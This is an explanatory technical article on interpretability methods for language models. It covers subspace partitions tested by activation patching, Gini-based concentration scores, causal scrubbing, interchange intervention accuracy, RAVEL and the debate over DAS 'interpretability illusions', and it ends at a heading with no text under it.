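Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A position swap changes it to "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is still the repeated name, but he now comes first. A name swap gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The repeated name is now Mary, but it is still the second name in the first clause. Together, the two swaps separate which name is repeated from where it first occurs.

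In the previous-token test, the patch makes "and" look as though it follows "John", and "went" as though it follows "Mary". At the second "John", the heads that attend to the token after the first "John" therefore attend to "and" instead of "went". They pass on the wrong position, so the heads that select the answer avoid "Mary" instead of "John".

For the four IOI tests, Huang and Hahn measured the change in logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities:

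$$\Delta_{\text{IOI}}=\bigl(\ell^{\text{Mary}}_{\text{clean}}-\ell^{\text{John}}_{\text{clean}}\bigr)-\bigl(\ell^{\text{Mary}}_{\text{patched}}-\ell^{\text{John}}_{\text{patched}}\bigr)$$

The effect is positive if the patch reduces the model's preference for the right name. For the start-year test, they measured the drop in the total probability of valid end years:

$$\Delta_{\text{year}}=P_{\text{clean}}(33,\dots,99)-P_{\text{patched}}(33,\dots,99)$$

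This is the formula for a start year of 1732, and the range changes with the year. Each effect is an average over 1,000 prompts with random names or years and random sentence templates. The order of the names in the IOI prompts was also random.

### Measuring concentration

If NDM has found the model's variables, each piece of information should sit mainly in one subspace, and patching that subspace should have a much larger effect than patching any other. Huang and Hahn measure this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For effects $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_S$ of the $S$ subspaces it is

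$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\Delta_i-\Delta_j|}{2S\sum_{i}\Delta_i}$$

It is 0 if all effects are equal and $(S-1)/S$ if only one subspace has any effect. If $k$ subspaces share the effect equally and the others have none, it is $1-k/S$.

In the start-year test, Huang and Hahn found these effects for the 13 subspaces after layer 9, in percentage points of probability and ordered here from largest to smallest:

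| Subspace | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 64 | 128 | 64 | 96 | 32 | 32 | 96 | 32 | 32 | 64 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Effect | 29.7 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The effects add up to 45.0, and the absolute differences over all ordered pairs add up to 841.2. So

$$G=\frac{841.2}{2\cdot 13\cdot 45.0}\approx 0.72$$

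The highest possible coefficient with 13 subspaces is 0.92. Subspace 4 accounts for about two thirds of the summed effects, and subspace 0, the next largest, accounts for 12%. From examples like this one, Huang and Hahn conclude that a partition should score above 0.6. At around 0.5 the effect spreads over quite a few subspaces, and below 0.3 they see no real concentration. The coefficient does not measure the size of the effects, since multiplying all of them by ten leaves it unchanged.

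#### Allowing for size and variance

A partition with one huge subspace and many tiny ones could score well merely because the huge one would hold most of the target information along with most of everything else. Huang and Hahn therefore also compute the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions. In the start-year test, the effect per dimension is 0.46 points for subspace 4 and 0.04 for subspace 0, and the coefficient falls only slightly, to 0.67.

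Even ordinary differences in subspace size raise the unadjusted score. The subspaces after layer 4 have between 32 and 128 dimensions, and an effect spread evenly over all 768 dimensions would score 0.28. When Huang and Hahn split the residual stream along its original axes into blocks of these sizes, the score on the previous-token test was 0.33, but 0.05 when measured per dimension.

A partition could also inflate the effect per dimension by packing the directions along which activations vary most, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds, into a few small subspaces. Those subspaces would then hold a lot of every kind of information per dimension. A third version therefore divides each effect by the subspace's variance. The start-year test scores 0.78 on this version. Dividing by variance can also give a subspace too low a score if it carries the target information but varies a lot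 for some other reason.

### How NDM compares with other partitions

On average across the five tests and three versions, NDM scored 0.71. The PCA partition scored 0.38 when the smallest subspaces received the directions with the most variance, and 0.32 when they received those with the least. A random rotation and the original axes each scored 0.21.

The best alternative, at 0.56, came from sparse autoencoders. Huang and Hahn grouped the autoencoder's features by the similarity of their directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and took the main directions of each reconstruction as a subspace. NDM beats this alternative on average, but not on every test:

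| Test | NDM: effect, per dimension, per variance | Autoencoder groups: effect, per dimension, per variance |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 |
| Position, layer 6 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 |
| Position, layer 8 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 |
| Name, layer 8 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 |
| Start year, layer 9 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 |

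The autoencoder partition has 7 to 9 subspaces per layer, compared with 11 to 13 for NDM, so its highest possible score is about 0.04 lower on average. This is far less than the gap of 0.15.

The previous-token result is by far the clearest. Patching one subspace lowers the logit difference by 3.60, which changes the odds between the two names by a factor of about 37, and patching any other subspace lowers it by at most 0.03.

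Both tests after layer 8 give weaker results. In the position test, one 32-dimensional subspace has an effect of 2.31, and the next two have effects of 0.78 and 0.30. The effect is fairly concentrated, but the score per unit of variance is only 0.38, lower than for one of the PCA partitions. This is probably because the subspace with the largest effect is the one mentioned earlier whose activations differ mainly in length, so dividing by variance shrinks its effect more than the others. The low score alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the partition failed.

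The result on the name test is weak. A score of 0.50 would result if six of the 12 subspaces after layer 8 shared the effect equally. The autoencoder partition reaches 0.74 on the same test but only 0.31 per dimension, so it probably keeps the name together by putting it in a large subspace that also holds much other information.

### Choosing the partition on the tests that judge it

The partition behind these scores was the best of 24 on these same five tests, with averages ranging from 0.52 to 0.71. Its average of 0.71 is therefore probably somewhat too high as an estimate of how well it would do on other information.

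Picking the best setting does not explain NDM's lead, however. The median of the 24 scores is 0.63, and 22 of them are at least 0.57, while the best autoencoder partition, also found by a search, scored 0.56. The two best NDM settings both used the largest pool of neighbours and the longer training schedule, so part of their advantage over the other settings is probably real. The training text also mattered. The best setting's score dropped from 0.71 to 0.61 with OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data.

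New prompts for the same five tests would add little, because an average over 1,000 prompts is already fairly stable. A useful held-out test would involve information not used in the selection. One could choose the settings on the four IOI tests and report only the start-year test, or freeze the partition and try it on another task. Researchers have already traced circuits in GPT-2 Small for gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement. If one subspace also dominated in those tasks, that would be much better evidence that NDM finds variables in general.

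*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) patches the activations of an eight-dimensional subspace between a model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. The subspace's dimension, the patched layers and the kind of replacement were fixed before anyone saw results on AIME, a mathematics competition. Putting the original model's values into the trained one lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, or 75% of the gap between the two models. A PCA subspace accounted for 22% of the gap, and a random one had practically no effect.

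### Averages over unlike prompts

The published scores are based on average effects, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such averages can combine prompts the model handles differently. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects for the connections in GPT-2 Small on single IOI prompts and found that they varied widely. They recommend resampling the prompts many times and reporting how much the result changes. If the subspace tests saved the effect on each prompt, this resampling would need no further runs of the model.

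Some of the variation in the start-year test follows from its design, because the counterfactual year always ends in 01. If a perfectly successful patch made the model spread its probability evenly over 02 to 99, 98% of the probability would still fall on valid years for a start year ending in 03, but only 9% for one ending in 90. The average of 29.7 points therefore depends on which start years the prompts contain.

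For IOI, the order of the names may matter more. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that GPT-2 Small's circuits fall into two groups, one for each order. Head 9 of layer 9, which copies the answer, receives very different signals in the two groups. The model tags the right name as the second item of a pair when it comes second, but relies on more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first.

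A position swap changes this order, so it may replace one kind of signal with another. In Huang and Hahn's account, the swap instead changes the value of a single variable. The signals that Franco and colleagues describe reach the last token just before layer 9, where both of NDM's weaker tests apply their patches.

Averaging effects across groups of prompts can hide concentration but can't create it. If each group has a positive total effect, the Gini coefficient of the combined effects can't exceed the average of the groups' own coefficients, weighted by their total effects. The previous-token score of 0.89 is close to the maximum of 0.91, so the same subspace must dominate for both name orders. In the name test, two subspaces that each had an effect for only one order would still give 0.83, so name order alone can't explain a score of 0.50. Separate scores for each order would show how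 much name order contributes.

Templates can have a similar effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that different templates activate different circuits in GPT-2 Small on IOI, Greater-than and subject-verb agreement. For agreement, the prompts split into two groups whose circuits hardly overlapped. The pattern also varies between models. Franco and colleagues found that Pythia-160M is affected more by wording than by name order. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses similar circuits for both name orders but a different one for passive sentences.

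Different circuits may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on the same copying task, using words from different frequency ranges. The circuits differed, but connections found for only one range helped on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. Repeated extractions from the same range also gave different circuits with the same accuracy. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and in those models the benefit did not transfer.

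The same kind of check would suit subspaces. One would find the subspace with the largest effect on one name order or template, then measure its effect on the others. If it still has the largest effect, the differences between circuits matter little for the claim that the subspace holds one variable.

### Remembered facts against stated facts

Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B prompts that contradict what the models had learned. One prompt states that Max Planck's Nobel Prize was in Literature, and later repeats the statement but stops just before the field. The model can complete it with "Literature", copied from the prompt, or "Physics", recalled from training. They kept only laureates whose field the model could recall, which left 552 of 927 for Qwen and 719 for Gemma.

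They made two counterfactual inputs for each prompt:

- **Param Corrupt** replaces both mentions of Max Planck with the same made-up name. The model knows nothing about this person, but it can still copy the field from the text.
- **Context Corrupt** replaces only the first mention. The model still knows Planck's field, but the text no longer says anything about Planck.

The made-up names have the same number of tokens as the real ones, so each token has a counterpart to patch from. Because nobody knew which tokens carried the relevant information, Huang and Hahn patched one subspace at all tokens at once.

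In the clean run, Qwen gave the answer from the text about 60% of the time. Patching the whole state at layer 11 with Param Corrupt raised this to 100%, and so did patching only subspace 2, which has 256 of the 1,536 dimensions. With Context Corrupt, patching subspace 2 did not change the share of answers from memory. Subspace 10, with 64 dimensions, showed the opposite pattern and affected only the use of the text. Gemma also had subspaces that strongly affected the use of one source of knowledge and barely affected the use of the other. In random, PCA and original-axis partitions, the two effects tended to increase together.

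This pattern is hard to attribute to general damage, since a patch that merely disrupted the model would probably have an effect with both counterfactual inputs. But the partitions again came from a search over settings, and Huang and Hahn chose the layer based on preliminary patching experiments.

They also caution that, without a known circuit, the result shows only that different subspaces mediate the two mechanisms. A subspace could affect the answer because it holds the remembered field, the person's name (which the model needs to look the field up), or a signal that the name has occurred before. A subspace that both mechanisms use would not count against the partition. And the separation may exist only in the middle layers, before the model has settled on one answer.

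A made-up name also removes knowledge instead of changing it, so the experiment can show that the model needs subspace 2 to answer from memory, but not that the subspace determines which answer it gives. Replacing Planck with a laureate in economics would test whether it does. If patching subspace 2 then made the model answer "Economics", the subspace would have to contain either the field itself or enough information about the person to retrieve it.

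## Swapping activations between contexts the interpretation treats as the same

Calling a subspace "previous token" implies that the output of the layers that read it depends on the previous token, and that nothing else in the subspace matters to that output. The patching experiments on GPT-2 Small tested the first claim. One can test the second by patching in the subspace's value from a very different context with the same previous token and checking that the output stays the same.

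### The two swaps on a previous-token subspace

Suppose a text contains "under a different licence", then "over her desk", and ends with "under". At the last "under", an induction head should copy the "a" that followed the first "under". To find that "a", the head needs information at its position about the previous token. If subspace 6 after layer 4 supplies this information, the output to measure is how much more likely the model makes "a" than "her" as the next word.

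A same-property swap replaces the subspace activation at "a" with its value at "my" in "The cat slept under my bed". The previous token is still "under", but the current token, the topic and the position are different. If the interpretation is right, the preference for "a" should hardly change. The model shouldn't start to predict "my", because the word the head copies should come from another part of the stream.

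In a changed-property swap, the new value comes from a token that follows a different word, such as "my" in "The cat jumped over my bed". The head should now fail to find "a". Also giving "her" a value from a token that follows "under" makes the prediction more specific, because the model should then favour "her". We would not expect this from a patch that merely damaged the model.

Four possible states of affairs lead to different results:

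| What is true of the subspace | New value from a token after "under" | New value from a token after another word |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is right | output holds | output changes as predicted |
| The reading is too broad: later layers also use the word before "under", which the subspace encodes too | output changes, unless that word matches as well | output changes |
| The reading is too narrow: the subspace encodes only that the previous word was a preposition | output holds | output holds for "over" but changes for "bought" |
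| No later layer uses the subspace for this output | output holds | output holds |

Both tests are necessary, because a subspace the model doesn't use passes the same-property test perfectly, and an interpretation that is too broad can pass the changed-property test. If the output changes when it should stay the same, further swaps that vary only the topic, only the position or only the current token can show what the interpretation left out.

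In practice, the output will always move a little, so the shift can be compared with the shift from patching in values from random tokens. Suppose random values shift the preference by 3 logits on average, and values from tokens with the same previous token shift it by 0.3. The previous token then accounts for about 90% of what the model uses in this subspace on these texts. The averages should be taken over absolute shifts, since shifts in opposite directions would otherwise cancel.

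The source of the new values also matters. The recovered contexts already have nearly the same subspace activation as the query, so swapping in their values will probably not change the output, whether or not the description is right. That swap tests the similarity threshold rather than the description. A test of the description has to include contexts that fit it but lie too far from the query for the search to return them. The Greater-than prompts that missed the usual threshold for "79" after layer 9 would be a good source, since patching in their values would show whether the difference in activation affects the model's output or only lowers the cosine similarity.

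### The missing half for NDM

Huang and Hahn ran only changed-property swaps on GPT-2 Small. In their previous-token test, the two prompts differ only in the order of two names, so the patched tokens "and" and "went", their positions and the topic are the same in both. The large effect of 3.60 therefore shows that the subspace holds information about the previous token that later layers use. The effect would have been just as large if the subspace also held the current token or the position, because the patch would have replaced those with identical values.

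They report no swap between unrelated contexts that share the named property, for this or any other NDM subspace. Their closest test is in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where patching subspace 2 from a prompt with a different first mention of the laureate left the share of answers from memory unchanged. We would expect this if the subspace supports recall, but the two prompts are nearly the same text, so the result gives little evidence about whether the subspace would work equally well with a value from an unrelated context.

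The missing swaps would be easy to run on the existing prompts. They would replace the subspace 6 activation at the token after the first "John" with the activation from a token that follows "John" in ordinary web text. The model should still answer "Mary". If it did so for most names and most source texts, the label "previous token" would be much better supported.

### Causal scrubbing

The general form of this test comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Redwood, an AI safety organisation, started from the idea that a hypothesis about a model implies which activations one may exchange without harming its performance. Causal scrubbing makes all of these exchanges at once:

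1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph. Each node is a property of the input and corresponds to one part of the model.
2. Pick a reference input at random and start from the model's output.
3. For each part that the hypothesis calls important, pick a random input that agrees with the reference on the named property, and take the part's activation from there. Treat whatever feeds into that part in the same way, working back to the tokens.
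4. For the parts that the hypothesis calls unimportant, take the activations from a random input.
5. Record the loss, repeat for many reference inputs, and average.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* explains that stating a claim about a subspace requires first splitting the activation into its projection onto the subspace and the remainder. The hypothesis is then that only the projection carries the property. This is a more demanding test than the swaps above, which leave the rest of the stream in place. In the "under" example, the induction head would have to find "a" using the previous-token block from one text and the remainder from another.

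Redwood used activations from real inputs because the usual alternatives, setting an activation to zero or to its average, can give the model a value it never produces. Both methods also remove all variation in the activation, and the model may depend on that variation even if a particular value carries no relevant information.

The score places the scrubbed model's loss between two reference points:

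$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when its outputs are paired with the wrong labels.

One of Redwood's two test cases is close to the previous-token subspace. In the simplest account of induction in a two-layer attention-only model, the head finds its target by the previous token alone. This hypothesis recovered 35% of the performance. Redwood then revised it to let the head compare three consecutive tokens, allow more information from the current position, and treat three earlier heads separately. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%, but it isn't clear how much the longer match contributed, because Redwood changed several things at once. Still, the result suggests that the natural label "previous token" can leave out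 much of what an induction head uses.

The other case was a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Two partial hypotheses about its attention heads recovered 88% and 84%, and a more detailed one that combined them recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses generally score lower because they permit more swaps.

#### What the percentage means

These percentages are hard to interpret, because a model that ignores its input can score higher than a scrubbed model. Only 26% of the strings in the second test were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% probability of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57, which is about 87% on the same scale. The scrubbed model that recovered 72% had a loss of 1.22.

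The scale is generous because a confident model does extremely badly with shuffled labels. The appendix justifies this baseline by saying that the aim is to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. It also acknowledges that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later commented on the post that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the numbers. He still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, but came to doubt that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toys. These comments concern explanations of whole behaviours. A claim about one subspace is much more modest, and the comparison with random values gives a clearer scale for judging it.

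### Wrong hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data, because both allow the same swaps. If they only tend to occur together, as a licensing topic and legal vocabulary do, swapping activations according to the wrong label will reduce performance only a little.

The method also needs other inputs with exactly the same value of the property. Many tokens follow "under", but with a label such as "around position 118" it is unclear how close two positions must be to count as the same. Redwood experimented with a version in which some swaps are more likely than others, which would suit such a label better, but had not settled how to define it.

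*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives an example of cancellation. A model adds up several numbers, the last of which is either 1 or −1, and its answer is always 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter, scrubbing replaces that number at random. The error then falls to 0 a quarter of the time, rises to 4 a quarter of the time, and otherwise stays at 2. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

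Looking at each input separately would expose this error. A commenter on the post suggests going further and comparing the whole output distribution before and after scrubbing. One reply was that the hypothesis would then have to account for random noise in the model's output, which may have nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. This objection seems fair for an average loss over general text, but it has less force for the swap test, because the claim being tested there is that the output on each text should stay the same, and the random-value patch shows how much change to expect.

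The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a way to cheat the test with a false hypothesis. In an invented game, a model has to give the last bit of a number's hash, which it cannot compute. It guesses in easy rounds and outputs "I don't know" in hard ones, where a wrong guess loses 20 points and a right one earns 10. The false hypothesis is that the model computes the right answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing then swaps in easy inputs on which the guess happens to match the right answer, and the average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6 points.

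A label for a subspace could have a similar problem. If the label were "the model is about to answer Mary", every permitted source for a swap would already lead to that answer, so a swap late in the model would almost automatically leave the output unchanged. Defining the property by the text alone is safer.

The best reply to these examples is to let an opponent choose among the swaps that the hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis is that only the previous token matters, the opponent may look for source texts with an unusual topic or position that do the most harm. The appendix suggests a related scheme in which the opponent adds detail to the hypothesis, but it doesn't settle what to do when the opponent's account of the model is incompatible with the original. This problem should seldom arise for a single subspace, because the two sides would disagree only about which contexts are interchangeable.

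Another criticism is that scrubbing can't distinguish between two ways of computing the same thing. For positive numbers, a model might compare 1/x with 1/y, while the hypothesis says it compares y with x. The two comparisons give the same result on every input, so the hypothesis passes. A reply to *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* points out that a hypothesis with more intermediate steps would fail if those steps were wrong. The criticism limits what scrubbing can show about how the model computes a property, but the swap test needs only that two contexts with the same property are interchangeable.

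### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers with a specific algorithm in mind can predict the exact output of each swap. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with addition. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1 to the tens, while adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If some part of the model stores the carry, patching it from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

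Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such predictions that come true:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal D}\mathbf 1\bigl\{\mathcal H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)=\mathcal N_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)\bigr\}$$

Here $b$ is the ordinary input, $c$ is the counterfactual input, and $\mathcal D$ is the set of pairs $(b, c)$. $\mathcal H$ is the proposed algorithm, run on $b$ with the variable $X$ set to its value on $c$. $\mathcal N$ is the language model, run on $b$ with the features $\Pi$ patched from $c$. If $X$ has the same value on both inputs, the algorithm's output doesn't change, so the formula also covers same-property swaps.

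The pairs have to be chosen so that competing interpretations predict different outputs. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues wanted to separate the position of the right answer from its letter, so they used pairs in which both differ. If the patch carries the position (third, say), the model should give the letter of the third option in the ordinary question. If it carries the letter, the model should give the counterfactual letter, wherever it appears. With pairs that differed in only one respect, both interpretations could have predicted the same output.

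IIA has two weaknesses here. A reading that is far too broad can score highly if the test set has few same-property pairs, so it is better to report the two kinds of swap separately. IIA also usually counts only the most likely answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, describe this as a threshold on the log odds and note that it can hide how far a patch has moved them. A same-property swap that cut the preference for the right answer from 5 logits to 0.1 would still count as a success.

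### RAVEL's two demands

*RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark for finding the part of a model's state that holds one attribute of an entity, such as the continent of a city. Its Cause score measures whether patching that part from another entity changes the attribute as intended, and its Iso score measures whether the other attributes stay the same. For example, patching the language from Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should change the model's answer for the language spoken in Paris to Japanese, but leave its answer for the continent as Europe.

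Iso differs slightly from a same-property swap, which changes the source but not the question. Iso uses the same patch with a different question. Both can reveal that a subspace holds more than its label describes.

*RAVEL* varied the size of the patched part from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Patching larger parts generally changed the target attribute more reliably (higher Cause scores) but also disturbed other attributes more (lower Iso scores). NDM's subspaces in GPT-2 Small take up between 4% and 25% of the stream, so a large patching effect in one of the bigger subspaces is weaker evidence for a narrow label than the same effect in a smaller one.

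One can also train for both demands. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace by adjusting it until patching produces the intended output, which by itself rewards only Cause. The multi-task version in *RAVEL* adds the average error on the attributes that should stay the same:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{Cause}}(A)+\frac{1}{|\mathcal A\setminus\{A\}|}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathcal L_{\text{Iso}}(A^*)$$

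$A$ is the target attribute, $\mathcal A$ is the set of all attributes, and each $A^*$ is one of the others.

### How current methods score

Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of finding such variables in four language models. Some methods start from the original coordinates, principal components or sparse-autoencoder features, and learn from labelled examples which of them to patch. DAS learns the subspace itself. In a follow-up competition, one team added two non-linear variants of DAS, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report alongside the earlier results. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer, in per cent:

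| What the method patches | Continent | Country | Language | Carry in addition | Position of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 62 | 53 | 57 | 45 | 68 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 65 |
| Selected principal components | 74 | 54 | 57 | 56 | 74 |
| Selected original coordinates | 80 | 59 | 64 | 58 | 73 |
| DAS subspace | 83 | 64 | 70 | 65 | 91 |
| DAS with a simple non-linearity | 89 | 79 | 79 | 65 | not reported |
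| DAS with a small network | 89 | 78 | 79 | not reported | 94 |

The first three columns come from the RAVEL task. DAS did best of the original methods, and autoencoder features did no better than plain coordinates. This is a reason for caution about context-based interpretations, because a feature can be easy to describe from the passages that activate it and still be a poor way to intervene on the variable the model uses.

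No method isolated the carry well. Either they all failed to find it, or Llama doesn't add by carrying a 1 as hypothesized. IIA can't distinguish these explanations because it tests the location and the proposed algorithm together.

The non-linear variants did clearly better on the RAVEL attributes, but Arad and colleagues advise caution. Such methods are flexible enough to find a variable that the model doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Even linear DAS can find a subspace with a larger effect than the whole state. NDM is less prone to this error because it never trains on the model's output, although Huang and Hahn did use patching scores to choose among partitions.

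Neither set of results includes NDM. NDM would fit the benchmark's format, which allows any rotation of the stream, and Huang and Hahn have released a trained partition for Gemma-2-2B, one of the benchmark's models. The test would use the training examples only to choose which blocks to patch.

Huang and Hahn took their Nobel laureates from RAVEL's data but chose not to use its test. A city's country largely determines its continent, and NDM tends to merge variables that share so much information. NDM might therefore put both in one block. That block would score well on Cause and badly on Iso, even though NDM had worked as intended. A fairer test would use properties that vary independently in ordinary text, such as the previous token and the position.

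## When a patching effect misleads

Patching can produce a clear effect along a direction that the model does not use. Suppose part of a model's state has two coordinates, which are (1, 0) on one input and (−1, 0) on another. Later layers read only the second coordinate. It is 0 on both inputs, so this part of the state has nothing to do with any difference between the two outputs. Now run the model on the second input and patch in the first input's value along the direction $d=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

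$$(-1,0)+\bigl(d\cdot(2,0)\bigr)\,d=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. Replacing the whole state gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged. Patching the perpendicular direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, gives (0, −1), which moves the output equally far the other way. The two effects cancel when the components along both directions change together, as they always do when the input changes from one to the other.

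Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The patched direction mixes a disconnected part, which differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but hardly differs between the inputs. Patching writes some of the difference along the disconnected part into the dormant part.

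### The illusion in GPT-2 Small

MLPs are a likely place for this to happen. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units, and a matrix turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream, discarding at least 2,304 dimensions. The discarded dimensions still vary with the input, so a disconnected direction that tracks a given property is easy to find. The matrix can also write in any direction of the stream, which supplies the dormant part. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect an illusory direction in most MLPs that sit between two components communicating through the stream.

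They tested this on the IOI task, using DAS to train one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token. Each direction was meant to carry the position of the repeated name. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
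| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the answer-copying heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer favours the right name on average, and −8% means it favours that name slightly more than before. Patching one direction in the MLP therefore removes nearly half of the model's average preference for the right name, although patching the entire MLP has no such effect. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

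The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. The direction kept most of its effect without the part that the answer-copying heads can't read. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most shifts those heads' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to supply the position information also write to the direction DAS found. DAS can therefore find either a real variable or an illusory one, and we can't tell which from the size of the effect.

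### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Their main argument, a geometric one, is that activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers write to, and there is no reason for these to avoid the directions that later weights map to zero. Even a faithful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part, and a test that removes this part may reject a good explanation.

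Wu and colleagues show this on a toy network that Makelov and colleagues built to explain the illusion. It turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which is just $x$. The third coordinate carries the signal, yet when Wu and colleagues remove the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, only 20% of the patching effect remains. If $x$ is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the output rises to 1.8 instead of 5.

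The genuine direction keeps only 20% of its effect because what remains of it is shorter than 1, which weakens the patch. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires, the full effect returns. The direction they call illusory also keeps its full effect when rescaled, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, more than the genuine direction's 20%. Wu and colleagues are therefore right, with or without rescaling, that the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network.

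They also think the evidence from real models is weak. They count flipping 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find any structure, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right and DAS reached about 85% in their own work on another task. They add that a percentage fall in logit difference can mislead. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model behaves as before. The warning is fair, but it doesn't fit the IOI result well, because the model starts with an average preference of about 3.5 logits. A 46.7% fall is therefore roughly 1.6 logits, which cuts the odds by a factor of about five.

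Makelov and colleagues reported a second case, in which directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL changed which facts the model recalled, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in. The objection is stronger here because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The direction only had to make the model return one known answer, and Wu and colleagues doubt that it would generalise to other facts.

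When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, DAS succeeded on about 70% of prompts in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree about where the position information is, but disagree about what an effect like the one in the MLP would mean if it were well supported. Wu and colleagues would treat it as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP might contain two subspaces whose contributions cancel, but they consider this unlikely, partly because random weights give the same result and partly because every MLP along the path would need such a pair. On either view, the MLP as a whole does not supply the position on ordinary prompts. Patching the whole component shows this, and anyone who wants to know what a subspace does in the model needs to know it.

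### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general rule. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two inputs' states at some place, and let $w$ be the gradient, which shows how the output responds to small changes there. Split the state into orthogonal parts, and let $\Delta_s$ be the portion of $\Delta$ that lies in part $s$. Then

$$\sum_s w\cdot\Delta_s=w\cdot\Delta$$

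To first order, ignoring curvature in the output, the effects of patching each part separately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole-state effect only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. In the opening example, the two parts have effects of 1 and −1, and the whole-state effect is 0. The rule holds for any orthogonal split, trained or not.

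For one pair of inputs, the largest effect that a single direction can have is $\tfrac12(w\cdot\Delta+\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert)$. The direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ achieves it. If the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ is $\theta$, this direction exceeds the whole state by a factor of

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\Bigr)$$

For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last state before the output. At that angle the factor is about 3.3, so a method that searches for large effects could find a subspace whose patching effect is well above that of patching the whole state.

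#### The role of the training objective

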